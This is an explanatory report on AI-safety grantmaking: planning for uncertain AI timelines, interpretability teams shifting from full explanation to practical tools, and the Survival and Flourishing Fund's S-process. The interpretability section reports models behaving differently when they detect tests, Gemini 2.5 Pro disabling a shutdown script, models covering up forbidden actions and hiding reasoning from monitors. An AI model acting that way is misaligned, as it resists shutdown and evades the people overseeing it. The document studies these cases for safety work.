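An organisation that needs eight years to grow has to begin soon to be ready for transformative AI in 2035, so a funder could accept both Cook and Corlouer's advice to spend quickly and Forethought's advice to aim at the middle date. For work that would improve the future once takeover has been avoided, such as preventing coups, Forethought tentatively favours planning for transformative AI to arrive ten or more years from now, because humanity is more likely to survive to benefit if it arrives that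 late.

How likely someone thinks catastrophe is can also change which arrival date they should plan for. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely may expect it mainly if AI comes unusually early, before anyone is ready, and so plan for that case. Someone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain if AI comes early may do better to choose slower projects, which still have a chance of success if AI comes later.

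### Projects that take years

Toby Ord, a philosopher and author of *The Precipice*, thinks most people are mistaken to argue over whether timelines are short or long. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he gives a median of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress, but his 80 per cent interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. Even Kokotajlo's forecast, when Ord wrote, ran from 2027 to after 2050. Since well-informed people disagree this much, Ord thinks nobody should plan around a single arrival year.

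He applies this to writing a book, which he expects would take about five years to have much effect. He puts the chance that transformative AI arrives first at one in five. If the book would then be worthless, it keeps 80 per cent of the expected value it would otherwise have. In general, if q is the chance that AI arrives before a project pays off, the project is worth starting only if its full value is more than 1/(1 − q) times that of the best quick alternative.

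For Ord, the book has to be 1.25 times as good as the alternative. Ana and Ben, the two grantmakers, agreed about expanding a research group, but they would often disagree about the book. Ana puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at 80 per cent, so for her the book would have to be 5 times as good as the alternative. Ben puts the chance at 15 per cent, so for him it would have to be only about 1.2 times as good. The same thresholds apply to the student choosing between a five-year doctorate and a safety job. If the doctorate would make her three times as useful, she should take it on Ben's estimate and turn it down on Ana's.

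This calculation undervalues slow projects that do some good along the way. Elmore points out that a doctoral student can campaign, and she did some organising herself as a student at Harvard. The calculation also overvalues slow projects in one way, because safety work is more neglected now than it probably will be later, which makes quick work more valuable. Ord allows for this and still guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will remain the best about half the time.

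Ord wrote before the AI Futures group's latest forecast, and anyone who accepts that forecast should discount slow projects far more heavily. He also thinks governments and universities do too little to prepare for AI arriving early, while specialists in AI risk may be doing too little work whose benefits come late. A foundation adding to what specialists already fund might therefore choose a slow project that a government starting from nothing should leave for later.

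| Grant or career | If AI comes within about 3 years | If it comes in 10 years or more | Does the date change the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate or safety job | Job | Often the doctorate | Yes |
| Outreach to school and university students | Little value | Can be very valuable | Yes |
| Candidates for state or junior office | Too junior to matter in time | May reach high office | Yes |
| Safety research community in China | Too slow to build | More valuable, as China may lead | Yes |
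| Detailed plans using existing safety methods | Most valuable | May go out of date | Yes |
| Founding a research field or movement | Usually too slow | Can grow many times over | Yes |
| Specialising in one American party | Republicans | Either | Yes |
| Expanding a strong research group | Worth doing | Worth doing, and it can change subject | Usually not |
| Audits of AI models and whistleblower protection | Worth doing | Worth doing | No |
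| Campaigning for a pause | Worth doing, for supporters | Worth doing, for supporters | Only its pace and tactics |

*Drawn from Forethought, Ord, and Elmore and her respondents, with earlier examples from the report.*

A funder can sometimes avoid choosing between planning for early AI and planning for late AI. Those who plan for early AI can make a new plan if it doesn't arrive, but those who plan for late AI may get no second chance if it comes early. That favours preparing for the early date first, provided the slow work can wait. Some of it can't, because a movement or a research field develops over successive years, and more money in 2034 won't make up for the years lost. Delaying a doctoral scholarship should do little harm, since the funder could offer it again next autumn, and by then it will know whether the forecast for 2027 is on course.

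## Whether neural networks can be fully explained

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a neural network. Leading teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic once hoped to explain whole networks, but by December 2026 both had prioritized tools that give partial explanations. The underlying dispute is whether researchers can fully explain a network soon enough to help. This dispute is a useful case for the four-step test because researchers changed what they worked on and published their reasons.

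A language model produces text by passing long lists of numbers, called activations, through layers of simulated neurons. Anyone who runs the model can see every number, but the numbers aren't labeled with what they represent. Researchers who want a full account try to reconstruct the computation, as a programmer might recover source code from a finished program. With such an account, they could check whether a model was planning to deceive its users, which they would otherwise have to guess from its answers.

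### The method that disappointed

The first researchers looked for single neurons that stood for single concepts, such as cats. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) explains that they came to believe models represent concepts with combinations of neurons. For example, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". A model can then represent far more concepts than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) described resolving superposition as the focus of Anthropic's work at the time.

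A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to represent a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a very long list, and to rebuild the activations from those features alone. Ideally each feature stands for one recognisable concept, so a person can see which concepts the model is using.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from the team reported on whether the method was useful for a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They were most interested in prompts unlike the training data, where they had expected a detector built from readable features to be more reliable. The detector did worse than a linear probe, which takes much less compute and finds one direction in the activations that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. The team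 then gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got a similar result across many datasets. Sparse autoencoders at first also seemed promising for other jobs, such as finding faulty data, but the researchers did about as well with simple alternatives. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they write that they "really wanted SAEs to win", which makes the negative result more believable. But two of the paper's five authors were also on the DeepMind team, so the two results are not fully independent.

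These experiments tested one method, mostly on tasks where the researchers already knew what they were looking for, so they are much weaker evidence about whether anyone can ever explain a whole network. In the same year, a reader of Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* commented that DeepMind was criticizing sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was praising them. Anthropic's researchers had found signs of small-scale planning inside a model, an unexpected result that a probe for a known concept would miss.

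### From one method to the whole aim

In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues said their team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and now chose problems that matter for making advanced AI safe. The team would measure progress with "proxy tasks", tests on today's models that stand in for the real problem. Six of the eight had also co-written the earlier negative results.

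Their main example came from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour. The rate of such behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to zero, because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. A team under Jack Lindsey subtracted a direction linked to this awareness from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They had found the direction by comparing a single pair of prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite all the work the field had put into them.

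DeepMind's researchers wanted to know why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. They read the model's written reasoning and guessed that it was confused about whether finishing its maths problems took priority over allowing the shutdown. When they told it that shutdown came first, it always complied, so they didn't need to examine the network's internal workings.

Nanda and his colleagues thought a full explanation was still far off, though they didn't claim it was impossible. Sparse autoencoders lose some of the information in a network's activations, and this error showed no sign of going away. Also, when researchers disable one part of a network to find out what it does, other parts may take over its function.

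Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change over the following year. Lindsey (2026) described it on 3 December in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had focused mainly on fully understanding how models work. It now gives more weight to research that should help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, though it still does some basic science.

According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor only the written reasoning may miss more. Models have also attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needs to find out why. Lindsey adds that explaining neural networks completely has proved difficult, but translating a model's internal activity into text is proving feasible.

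Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe one such translator in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One language model turns an activation into a written description, a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and the researchers train both to make the rebuilt activation more accurate. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, this tool helped reveal cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The descriptions can be wrong. A 2026 critique, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects that the translator may invent the thoughts its users want to monitor, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation produced the explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings with other methods.

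| | Google DeepMind, early 2025 | Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work cut back | Fundamental research on sparse autoencoders | Complete reverse-engineering | Full explanation as the main focus |
| Work chosen instead | Other interpretability research | Problems with a measurable safety payoff | Monitoring models and investigating misbehaviour |
| Belief that changed | Sparse autoencoders will beat simpler tools | Full explanation is the best aim for the team | Written reasoning will keep revealing most problems |
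| Main evidence | Defeat by linear probes | Slow progress, and successes with partial understanding | Unwritten reasoning, real incidents and better partial tools |

*The beliefs are a reading of the reasons each team gave.*

Neither company appears to have said how many people changed projects. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours in September 2025, said the whole field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

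### Tractability, time and the value of partial tools

A team could switch from seeking a full explanation to building partial tools because it now thinks a full explanation is harder to reach, or because it thinks there is less time. Suppose a full explanation would do 10 units of good if it came in time and nothing otherwise, while partial tools would certainly do 1 unit. If a team sees a 40 per cent chance that a full explanation is reachable, and a 50 per cent chance that it would then come in time, the expected value of seeking one is 0.4 × 0.5 × 10 = 2 units. Any one of three changes would make partial tools the better choice.

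| Change in the team's beliefs | Full explanation | Partial tools |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 |
| Chance that it is reachable falls to 15% | 0.75 | 1 |
| Chance that it comes in time falls to 20% | 0.8 | 1 |
| Partial tools turn out three times as useful | 2 | 3 |

DeepMind's first decision did not depend on AI timelines. A probe that costs less and works better is the better detector whether transformative AI arrives in 2027 or 2050.

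The second decision rested on two separate arguments. Nanda and his colleagues think research moves faster when experiments regularly show whether it is working, and they would want such feedback even if AGI were 20 years away. They also think AGI is likely enough to arrive within two to five years that they prefer work that would be useful by then. They think either argument alone would justify at least part of the new approach. If so, disagreement about when AGI will arrive should have little effect on this team's choices, though someone confident that it is very far off would see less reason to hurry.

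At Anthropic, the last row of the table seems to have mattered a lot. Partial tools became more valuable as written reasoning became a less reliable guide and as incidents needed explaining. That could have justified the change even if the team had been as hopeful about a full explanation as before. But Lindsey also mentions that the old aim was difficult, and it isn't clear from his post which reason was decisive. A company with a misbehaving model needs an answer soon regardless of its long-term forecasts, so a planning horizon of 18 months isn't a forecast that transformative AI will arrive in 18 months.

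### The case for staying ambitious

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, answered DeepMind within a week in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), speaking for himself rather than OpenAI. He compares partial methods to debugging software by printing out a few values at a time, which gives small and possibly misleading clues, whereas a proper debugger can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. He also expects AGI to look very different from current models, so a safety method that works for unknown reasons could stop working without warning. People who understand why a method works have a better chance of predicting when it will fail.

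Gao disagrees that ambitious work lacks feedback. One test is to switch off everything outside the part of a network that supposedly explains a behaviour, and check whether the behaviour remains. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, which together have over 1,500 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, his team trained new networks designed to be easy to read, and he only guesses that the method will extend to existing ones. Every current technique scores zero on the strictest tests he knows.

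The disagreement is partly about what counts as evidence. Gao accepts a simpler and more faithful circuit as progress, while Nanda and his colleagues want to see a benefit on some practical task. DeepMind's results with probes therefore matter less to Gao than to them.

One of Gao's readers added that partial tools may ultimately achieve less than full understanding would. If developers train a model until a monitor stops raising alarms, the model may learn to hide its thoughts from the monitor. Someone who understood what caused the alarms could correct it directly, and might be harder to fool. The reader thought there might still be time to reach that understanding, because powerful AI could be more than a few years away and AI could do much of the research.

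Another reader replied that a person can't hold all the detail of a large network in mind, and can't be sure of any answer about it without ruling out hidden structure everywhere else. The reader asked what would still separate the ambitious side from the pragmatic side if it settled for answers that are merely more reliable. But the reader liked most of the ambitious projects, wanted the field to keep them, and thought the two sides might not disagree much about what to do. The dispute may therefore affect only how a funder supporting many teams divides the money, though a researcher who can join only one project still has to choose.

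A small chance of a very large gain can justify keeping a few of the field's teams on the ambitious aim, but not all of them. Nanda and his colleagues agree that this aim is "one bet among several". They claim only that the next researcher will probably do more good on practical problems. That depends on where everyone else is working. When DeepMind changed course, one of Gao's readers was glad that it and OpenAI were taking complementary approaches. Now that Anthropic has moved too, fewer people at the leading companies are pursuing a full explanation, so each remaining researcher matters more.

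Another reason is that researchers may find it harder to return to interpretability than to leave it. DeepMind's team has found that interpretability skills transfer well to practical safety problems. But the team aims to find out within two weeks whether an idea is working and to drop it if it shows no promise, and someone trained that way may be poorly prepared for a ten-year project. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic worried that the next generation of researchers would give up on deep science before learning what they had given up. The critic doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements, so people who think such improvements can make AI safe should usually prefer them.

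### Was the change right?

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged the pessimism about full explanations. According to thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata now thinks that he and much of the field misread the evidence for superposition. From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90 per cent of the units he examined have one main function. Some people at OpenAI called this a historic breakthrough, while interpretability researchers, including Gao, were much calmer. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) expects at least some of Goodfire's work to carry over to the leading companies' models, but notes that outsiders cannot check because those models' designs are secret.

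Knowing what most neurons do is also different from knowing how they work together. But suppose the finding doubled the chance that a full explanation is reachable, from 40 to 80 per cent, and partial tools were worth 3 units. Seeking a full explanation would then be worth 4 units to a team that still saw a 50 per cent chance of finishing in time, so that team should switch back to it. It would be worth only 1.6 units to a team that put that chance at 20 per cent, so that team should stay with partial tools. Expected arrival dates could therefore decide the choice, which they didn't do before the finding.

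DeepMind was right to cut back its research on sparse autoencoders, because they had performed worse than a method that took fewer resources on a task it cared about. The larger change in direction is harder to judge, since nobody knows what the same researchers would have discovered had they continued. Their move proves that the dispute could change what researchers work on, but a mistaken belief could have moved them just as easily.

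The larger change still looks right for these two teams. They can study new models and training records that outsiders rarely see, and those models already behave in ways that need explaining. But the companies have strong reasons of their own to pay for partial tools, so an outside foundation's next grant may do more good if it supports the ambitious work the companies have moved away from.

The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* (2026) reported that OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire or partnering with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. If OpenAI paid for a large ambitious programme, a foundation's money would add less. So far, Goodfire has agreed to more practical work with OpenAI. Its researchers will work inside the company mainly to monitor and debug training runs, as thezvi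 reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

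## Making grants while evaluators still disagree

Researchers may argue about interpretability for years, but a foundation has to choose this year's grants now. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) does this without waiting for its evaluators to agree. The main idea of its S-process, short for "simulation process", is to let each evaluator direct part of the money. Jaan Tallinn has helped direct about $150 million to more than 300 projects through SFF, according to Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026).

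### How the S-process works

SFF's evaluators read applications, talk to some of the applicants and discuss what they learn with each other. Each evaluator then draws a curve for each applicant, showing how much good the next dollar would do at every level of funding. In 2021, evaluators defined each curve by the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would do no good, and how the line bends between those two points. The funder draws similar curves for the evaluators, showing how much he values letting each one direct another dollar.

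An algorithm then hands out the money in small increments ($1,000 each in 2021). Each increment goes to the evaluator who is currently highest on the funder's curves, and then to the applicant who is currently highest on that evaluator's curves. Both then move down those curves, so the next increment may go elsewhere. Evaluators see simulated results during the round, vote on what to discuss, and revise their curves until the end of the last meeting (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). The funder can still adjust the grants afterwards.

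The curves tend to favor applicants who ask for a lot. Suppose an evaluator values the first dollar to either of two groups at 10, draws a straight line from there to zero at the most each group says it could use, and runs out of money when the next dollar is worth 5. A group that says it could use up to $200,000 gets $100,000, and a group that says it could use up to $400,000 gets $200,000. Evaluators can bend the lines to correct for this, but an evaluator from the 2021 round thought they didn't correct for it fully.

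### A round with two evaluators

Suppose a funder has $400,000 and trusts two evaluators, Ines and Jonas, equally. The applicants are a mathematics institute, a campaign for AI laws, and a course that trains safety researchers. To keep the example short, the algorithm hands out $100,000 at a time.

| Applicant | Ines's values | Jonas's values | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute | 10, 8 | 0, 0 | 5, 4 |
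| Campaign | 0, 0 | 10, 8 | 5, 4 |
| Course | 7, 7, 6, 6 | 7, 7, 6, 6 | 7, 7, 6, 6 |

*Units of good from each successive $100,000. The institute and the campaign can use only $200,000 each.*

If the funder delegates, Ines and Jonas take turns. Ines gives $100,000 to the institute and Jonas gives $100,000 to the campaign. Each then does the same again, because the 8 they get from a second grant is still more than the 7 they would get from the course. The course gets nothing, although it is the only applicant they both like. If the funder averages their values instead, the course gets all $400,000.

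Ines thinks the delegated round does 18 units of good, since she considers Jonas's half wasted. She thinks the averaged round does 26. Jonas's totals are the same, so both prefer averaging. But they would need an agreement that binds them both, because each would count less good after switching alone. If Jonas gave his half to the course while Ines kept funding the institute, she would count 18 + 14 = 32 units and he would count only 14, down from 18.

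A funder who thinks Ines and Jonas are equally likely to be right should also prefer averaging, which yields an expected 26 units, to delegating half the money to each, which yields 18. Even tossing a coin and letting the winner direct all the money would yield an expected 23. The winner would fund their favourite and then put $200,000 into the course, producing 32 units in total if they are right and 14 if they are wrong.

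The case for delegation is that an evaluator may have given a zero only because they didn't have time to look. Suppose Jonas never studied the institute and Ines never studied the campaign, but each would have agreed with the other if they had. The delegated round then does 18 + 18 = 36 units of good, and the averaged round still does 26. So averaging is better when both evaluators have studied the applicants and reached opposite conclusions, and delegation is better when each knows something the other doesn't.

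SFF's evaluators often can't study every applicant. Zvi (2026) reports in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that the latest round had more than 200 applications left after an initial filter, and that evaluators are supposed to spend about 30 hours on a round. That leaves about nine minutes per application, without counting time for meetings. Zvi, who has been an evaluator four times, says he always spends more than 30 hours, sometimes several times more, and still feels short of time.

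Averaging also gives evaluators more reason to exaggerate. If Ines tripled her values for the institute to 30 and 24, the averages would be 15 and 12, and the institute would get its full $200,000. Under delegation, tripling them would change nothing, because she already ranks the institute first and controls only her own half.

### The 2025 results

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) now uses both methods at once. Its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) describes dividing evaluators into a Main track of six people and two tracks of three people each, called Freedom and Fairness. The Freedom track looks for ways to stop AI from concentrating authority, and the Fairness track looks for ways to use AI to help people with little power. SFF also simulates an extra evaluator whose values are the average of everyone's, weighted so that each person has equal influence.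 An applicant's total is the sum of what it gets from the three tracks and the simulated evaluator.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists 88 recommendations, including these four.

| Applicant | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Simulated average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,607,000 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $1,245,000 | $26,000 | $0 | $40,000 | $1,311,000 |
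| FAR AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 | $919,000 |
| GovAI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 | $756,000 |
| Whole round | $14.97M | $13.99M | $1.8M | $3.58M | $34.33M |

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligent AI, got nearly all its money from one track. So did Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong. Thirty applicants got all their money from a single track. Under the simulated average, only 31 of the 88 applicants got money. The safety research group FAR AI got the most, and together with the policy research centre GovAI and a centre for AI journalism, it got 42 per cent of the total. If SFF had only averaged, many of the 88 would probably have received less or nothing.

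The columns show how much each track gave, which may not reflect its opinion of an applicant, because another track may have filled the need first. Suppose Jonas had valued the institute at 9 and 7, instead of 0, but still put the campaign first. Ines would have filled the institute's $200,000 need while he was funding the campaign, and the results would still show that he gave the institute nothing. Similarly, the Freedom track may have liked Lightcone but left it to the Main track.

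SFF has sometimes used this effect deliberately. In 2023 it waited for a sister fund, Lightspeed Grants, to settle $9.62 million of grants, and then took those into account so that nobody would get too much from the two funds together. (The sister fund's own announcement, *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, calls the method's assumptions "somewhat dubious but probably not too terrible".)

The tracks also have different purposes, but SFF says the evaluators crossed the boundaries so much that the distinctions became less meaningful. SFF expected the Freedom track to direct $2–4 million, but it directed $13.99 million. Applications aimed only at freedom received $1.11 million from the whole round.

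MIRI's figures may also reflect a conflict-of-interest rule. Two of the Main track's six evaluators were Nate Soares, MIRI's president, and Malo Bourgon, its chief executive. In 2021, evaluators couldn't fund applicants with whom they had a conflict of interest. If that rule still applied in 2025, at most four of the six could have given MIRI anything, and the $46,000 would be weak evidence of what the evaluators thought of it.

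SFF also pledged most of MIRI's money, $1,392,000, to match dollar for dollar what MIRI raised elsewhere by the end of 2025. FAR AI's pledge was $719,000 at 25 cents per dollar, so FAR AI would have to raise about $2.9 million to claim the full amount. The algorithm favoured applicants who accepted matching pledges, because it counted the outside money they would bring in. The totals therefore partly reflect the terms applicants chose.

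A project can get a grant despite strong opposition. Evaluators can publicly disown a recommendation, and at least two disowned the one for the company Ovelle Bio. The company still got $667,000, including $108,000 from the simulated average. SFF says the process generally favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about, and that the results don't represent the group's average opinion.

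The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20–40 million for 2026, with $10–20 million for the Main track and $2–4 million for each of five others: Freedom, Fairness, climate change, animal welfare, and human self-enhancement. Tallinn is the only funder named in that plan, whereas Manifund's estimate of $64 million includes Dustin Moskovitz's contribution.

Disagreement between evaluators probably affects more of the money now than it used to. In the 2021 round, which gave out $9.6 million, the evaluators could barely find enough worthwhile applicants, and an applicant needed to convince only one of them that a grant was better than saving the money. In 2026, Zvi would have been happy to see his choices receive far more than the round had available. When there are more good applicants than grants, an evaluator's ranking determines which of them get no funding.

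### A survey of exchange rates

Evaluators also disagree about the relative value of different kinds of work. In 2024 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked readers with experience in AI alignment, especially in grantmaking, to estimate these values numerically. He received 61 responses and excluded 11, mostly because the respondents failed a question testing whether they understood the instructions.

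Alexander avoided using dollars as the unit of value because people who control very different sums may value a dollar differently. The unit was instead the good done when a programme like MATS produces one more technical alignment researcher of typical quality. Respondents compared that with other things a funder could pay for, such as a new AI journalist or $1 million for a capable grantmaker who shared their values. The median answer to the $1 million comparison implied that one researcher was worth $125,000, though individual answers varied widely. Alexander rounded this to $100,000 and recommended the results only as a very rough starting point.

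Separating people with policy experience from people with technical experience made little difference to the results, and neither did giving more weight to the people Alexander trusted most. A reader who analysed the data found that people who valued better policy also tended to value think tanks, while outreach and technical work formed groups of their own. So respondents had fairly consistent preferences, but their backgrounds didn't predict those preferences well. A funder who picks half a panel from policy and half from research may not capture the range of opinion.

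The harshest criticism concerned policy. Respondents valued a five-point improvement in American AI policy about as much as $8.1 million for a good grantmaker, or 32.5 good explanatory videos. One critic found this far too low, given that the government can bind every leading AI company. Another thought $8 million might buy such an improvement, since influential think tanks were asking for $2–5 million. A third would have chosen the videos. They disagreed partly about what "five points" meant. The survey defined it as moving policy from the 50th percentile of likely policies to the 55th, ranked by the respondent's own idea of a good outcome. People who expect all the likely policies to be bad will see little value in that.

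Other readers argued about what the price of a researcher implied for MATS. Adding one person to a cohort cost $20,000–25,000, a fifth to a quarter of Alexander's rounded figure, which makes expansion look like a bargain. A critic objected that the last person admitted is worse than a typical graduate, and that other people have already paid to get each student to that point.

The test from earlier in the report helps here. If the direct cost were the only cost, expansion would be worthwhile if the extra graduate was worth at least about a quarter of a typical one. One commenter who defended expansion thought the figure was probably above 80 per cent. If both sides accept a figure above a quarter, their disagreement about quality doesn't affect the decision. The cost of earlier training still could, so it would be better to investigate that.

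### Dividing the money or settling the dispute

Before dividing a budget, a funder should work out how much resolving the disagreement would be worth. If the funder could learn whether Ines or Jonas was right, the full $400,000 would do 32 units of good, compared with 26 for an averaged round. The last $100,000 accounts for 7 of those units, so the funder should pay at most about $86,000 for the answer. A funder who would otherwise delegate half the budget to each evaluator should pay up to $200,000, because the right evaluator could do 18 units of good with the remaining half.

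Dividing is the sensible choice if the answer would come too late, or if the evaluators disagree about values that no study could settle.

The curves don't show which question evaluators need to settle. Zvi complains that evaluators have to make one number reflect many conflicting considerations. When Ines enters 10 and Jonas enters 0, they may disagree about when powerful AI will arrive, or about whether the institute's director is any good. A funder can find out by asking each of them what would change their number. If the answer is a reference check, making a phone call is more sensible than dividing the budget.

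Coefficient Giving has long split its money among worldviews it can't choose between. In 2016, when it was still named Open Philanthropy, it called this *worldview diversification*. A worldview here is a set of debatable beliefs and values that favours a certain kind of giving. One worldview might give great weight to the suffering of farmed animals, and another to people who will live centuries from now. Open Philanthropy decided to put substantial money behind each worldview it found highly plausible, instead of giving everything to the one it thought best.

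One reason for spreading money across worldviews was diminishing returns, which can make it the best choice even for someone who leans towards one worldview. Another reason applies when worldviews have no common unit of good. If the people who hold them had to agree on a rule before they knew which of them would control the most money, they might well guarantee each worldview a share, as insurance against getting nothing. Spreading the money also had practical benefits. A funder with staff in several fields learns about all of them, can expand in one if its views change, and is useful to donors with different priorities.

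The policy doesn't set the size of the shares. If every plausible worldview gets the same amount, a funder could double the share for AI risk just by splitting that worldview into one about misuse and another about loss of control. Basing the shares on credences avoids this, but then the funder has to assign a credence to a moral view, and people who disagree about morality will disagree about that credence too.

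A stronger objection is that a guaranteed share can do much less good than the funder could achieve by its own estimates. In the earlier comparison with GiveWell's charities, a funder who saw more than a 1 per cent chance that the concerned forecasters were right about AI should have given the next $1 billion to AI safety. Reserving half of it for malaria would save far fewer lives in expectation. The best reply is that those estimates rest on a guess about how much the money would reduce the risk, and a funder may reasonably refuse to commit all the money on that basis. This justifies dividing the money, but it doesn't support any particular split.

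Fixed shares also prevent useful trades. Suppose a foundation's AI team thinks a dollar in 2027 is worth two in 2030, while its health team thinks they are worth the same. The health team could lend the AI team $10 million in 2027 and get $15 million back in 2030. The health team would gain $5 million, and the AI team would get $10 million in 2027 for a repayment it considers worth $7.5 million at that time. Ines and Jonas could make a similar bargain by both funding the course. A funder who divides a budget should therefore let the people in charge of each part trade.

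### Several funders, one project

Separate funders have an extra problem: each would like someone else to pay for the projects they both want. Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, describes a platform meant to solve this with a version of the S-process. When two funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to what each is giving in the round. If one would fund a project up to $100,000 and the other up to $150,000, and their budgets are equal, each pays $50,000 of the first $100,000. The second funder then pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

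This reduces the advantage of waiting, since a funder who admits to wanting a project doesn't have to pay for all of it. A funder could still hide its interest and hope that others cover the cost. Zvi thinks people can game the system a little, but not without making it obvious.

The platform also lets evaluators ignore applications outside their field, which Zvi plans to do. Having to consider such applications made SFF's latest round very hard for its evaluators. A missing valuation is now more likely to mean that the evaluator hasn't looked at the application, which is when delegation works best. Evaluators receive 2 per cent of the money that funders direct through them, and the platform takes another 3 per cent. The fees would total $1 million on a round of $20 million, about the size Habryka expected for the first one. Lightcone Commons has since announced that it has decided its first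 round of grants.

### Grants that work against each other

Dividing a budget works badly when one evaluator thinks another's favourite does harm. Suppose Ines thinks the campaign does exactly as much harm as Jonas thinks it does good, and Jonas thinks the same about her institute. Each then values the delegated round at 18 − 18 = 0, so the funder would spend $400,000 on a result that both evaluators consider worthless. Averaging avoids this because the campaign and the institute each score 10 from one evaluator and −10 from the other, which average to zero, so the money goes to the course.

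The more people who can approve a harmful project, the more likely it is that one of them will. Suppose each of 12 evaluators has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking such a project is good, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.9¹², or 72 per cent. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Discussion between evaluators should lower the figure, but a process that favours projects because one person is excited about them will always be prone to this problem.

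In 2026 SFF's partner organisation, Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), set up a panel to deal with such cases. SFC takes responsibility for the effects of the grants it helps to make. It can refuse to handle a grant, and would most likely do so because it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), nine organisations joined. Each could give a positive or negative opinion on a proposed grant or abstain, and could also add comments.

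The panel has no power to decide anything. SFC at first told evaluators that the panel could approve or veto grants, and later blamed this on confusion among its staff. SFC usually tells evaluators how many opinions were positive and how many negative, but it keeps each organisation's answers private so that members can speak freely.

That arrangement gives SFC the views of people who know the field, but some have interests of their own. Of the four members who agreed to be named, three received SFF recommendations in 2025: FAR AI, the Center for AI Safety and the Foundation for American Innovation. They may be judging competitors or partners. A simple count of opinions also doesn't show how much harm the objectors expect, so two mild doubts count the same as two warnings of disaster.

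Lightcone Commons, by contrast, gives funders no way to block each other's grants, because Habryka wants people who strongly disagree to criticise each other's plans and still share the cost of projects they both like. A project that SFC refuses could apply there and would need only one willing funder.

If the worst outcome is that a project achieves nothing, one well-informed person's enthusiasm is reason enough to fund it. If several informed people expect it to do harm, the funder should find out why before funding it, even if that delays the grant. SFC expects to consult its panel more often if AI makes the world more chaotic, because more AI projects would then carry serious risks.

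### Projects that need a minimum sum

Dividing a budget can also leave every recipient with too little. In 2025 the research group Forethought got $103,000 from SFF in four parts, the smallest being $6,000. That is fine for an organisation with other income, but it wouldn't help someone who needs at least $300,000 to open a laboratory.

The S-process has trouble with such a project because, on its curves, each dollar can do no more good than the one before. For the laboratory, all the value comes from the last $100,000, after the first $200,000 has done nothing. If Ines enters those values truthfully, the algorithm never starts funding it. If she spreads the value evenly over the $300,000 and Jonas isn't interested, she spends her entire $200,000 and the laboratory still can't open.

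A funder who checks the results can fix this by adding the missing $100,000 or giving Ines's money to something else. The grant can also be conditional, so that the laboratory gets the $200,000 only if it raises the rest. Tallinn similarly offered $10 million for the first round of Lightcone Commons on condition that other funders gave $10 million too.

If Ines and Jonas both prefer large projects, the funder could let them take turns by year instead of by step. Ines would direct the whole $400,000 this year and Jonas would direct it next year. Each would have the same total as before, and each could open a laboratory. This wouldn't work if Jonas had a project that had to start this year, so the funder would have to ask them about deadlines before deciding who goes first.
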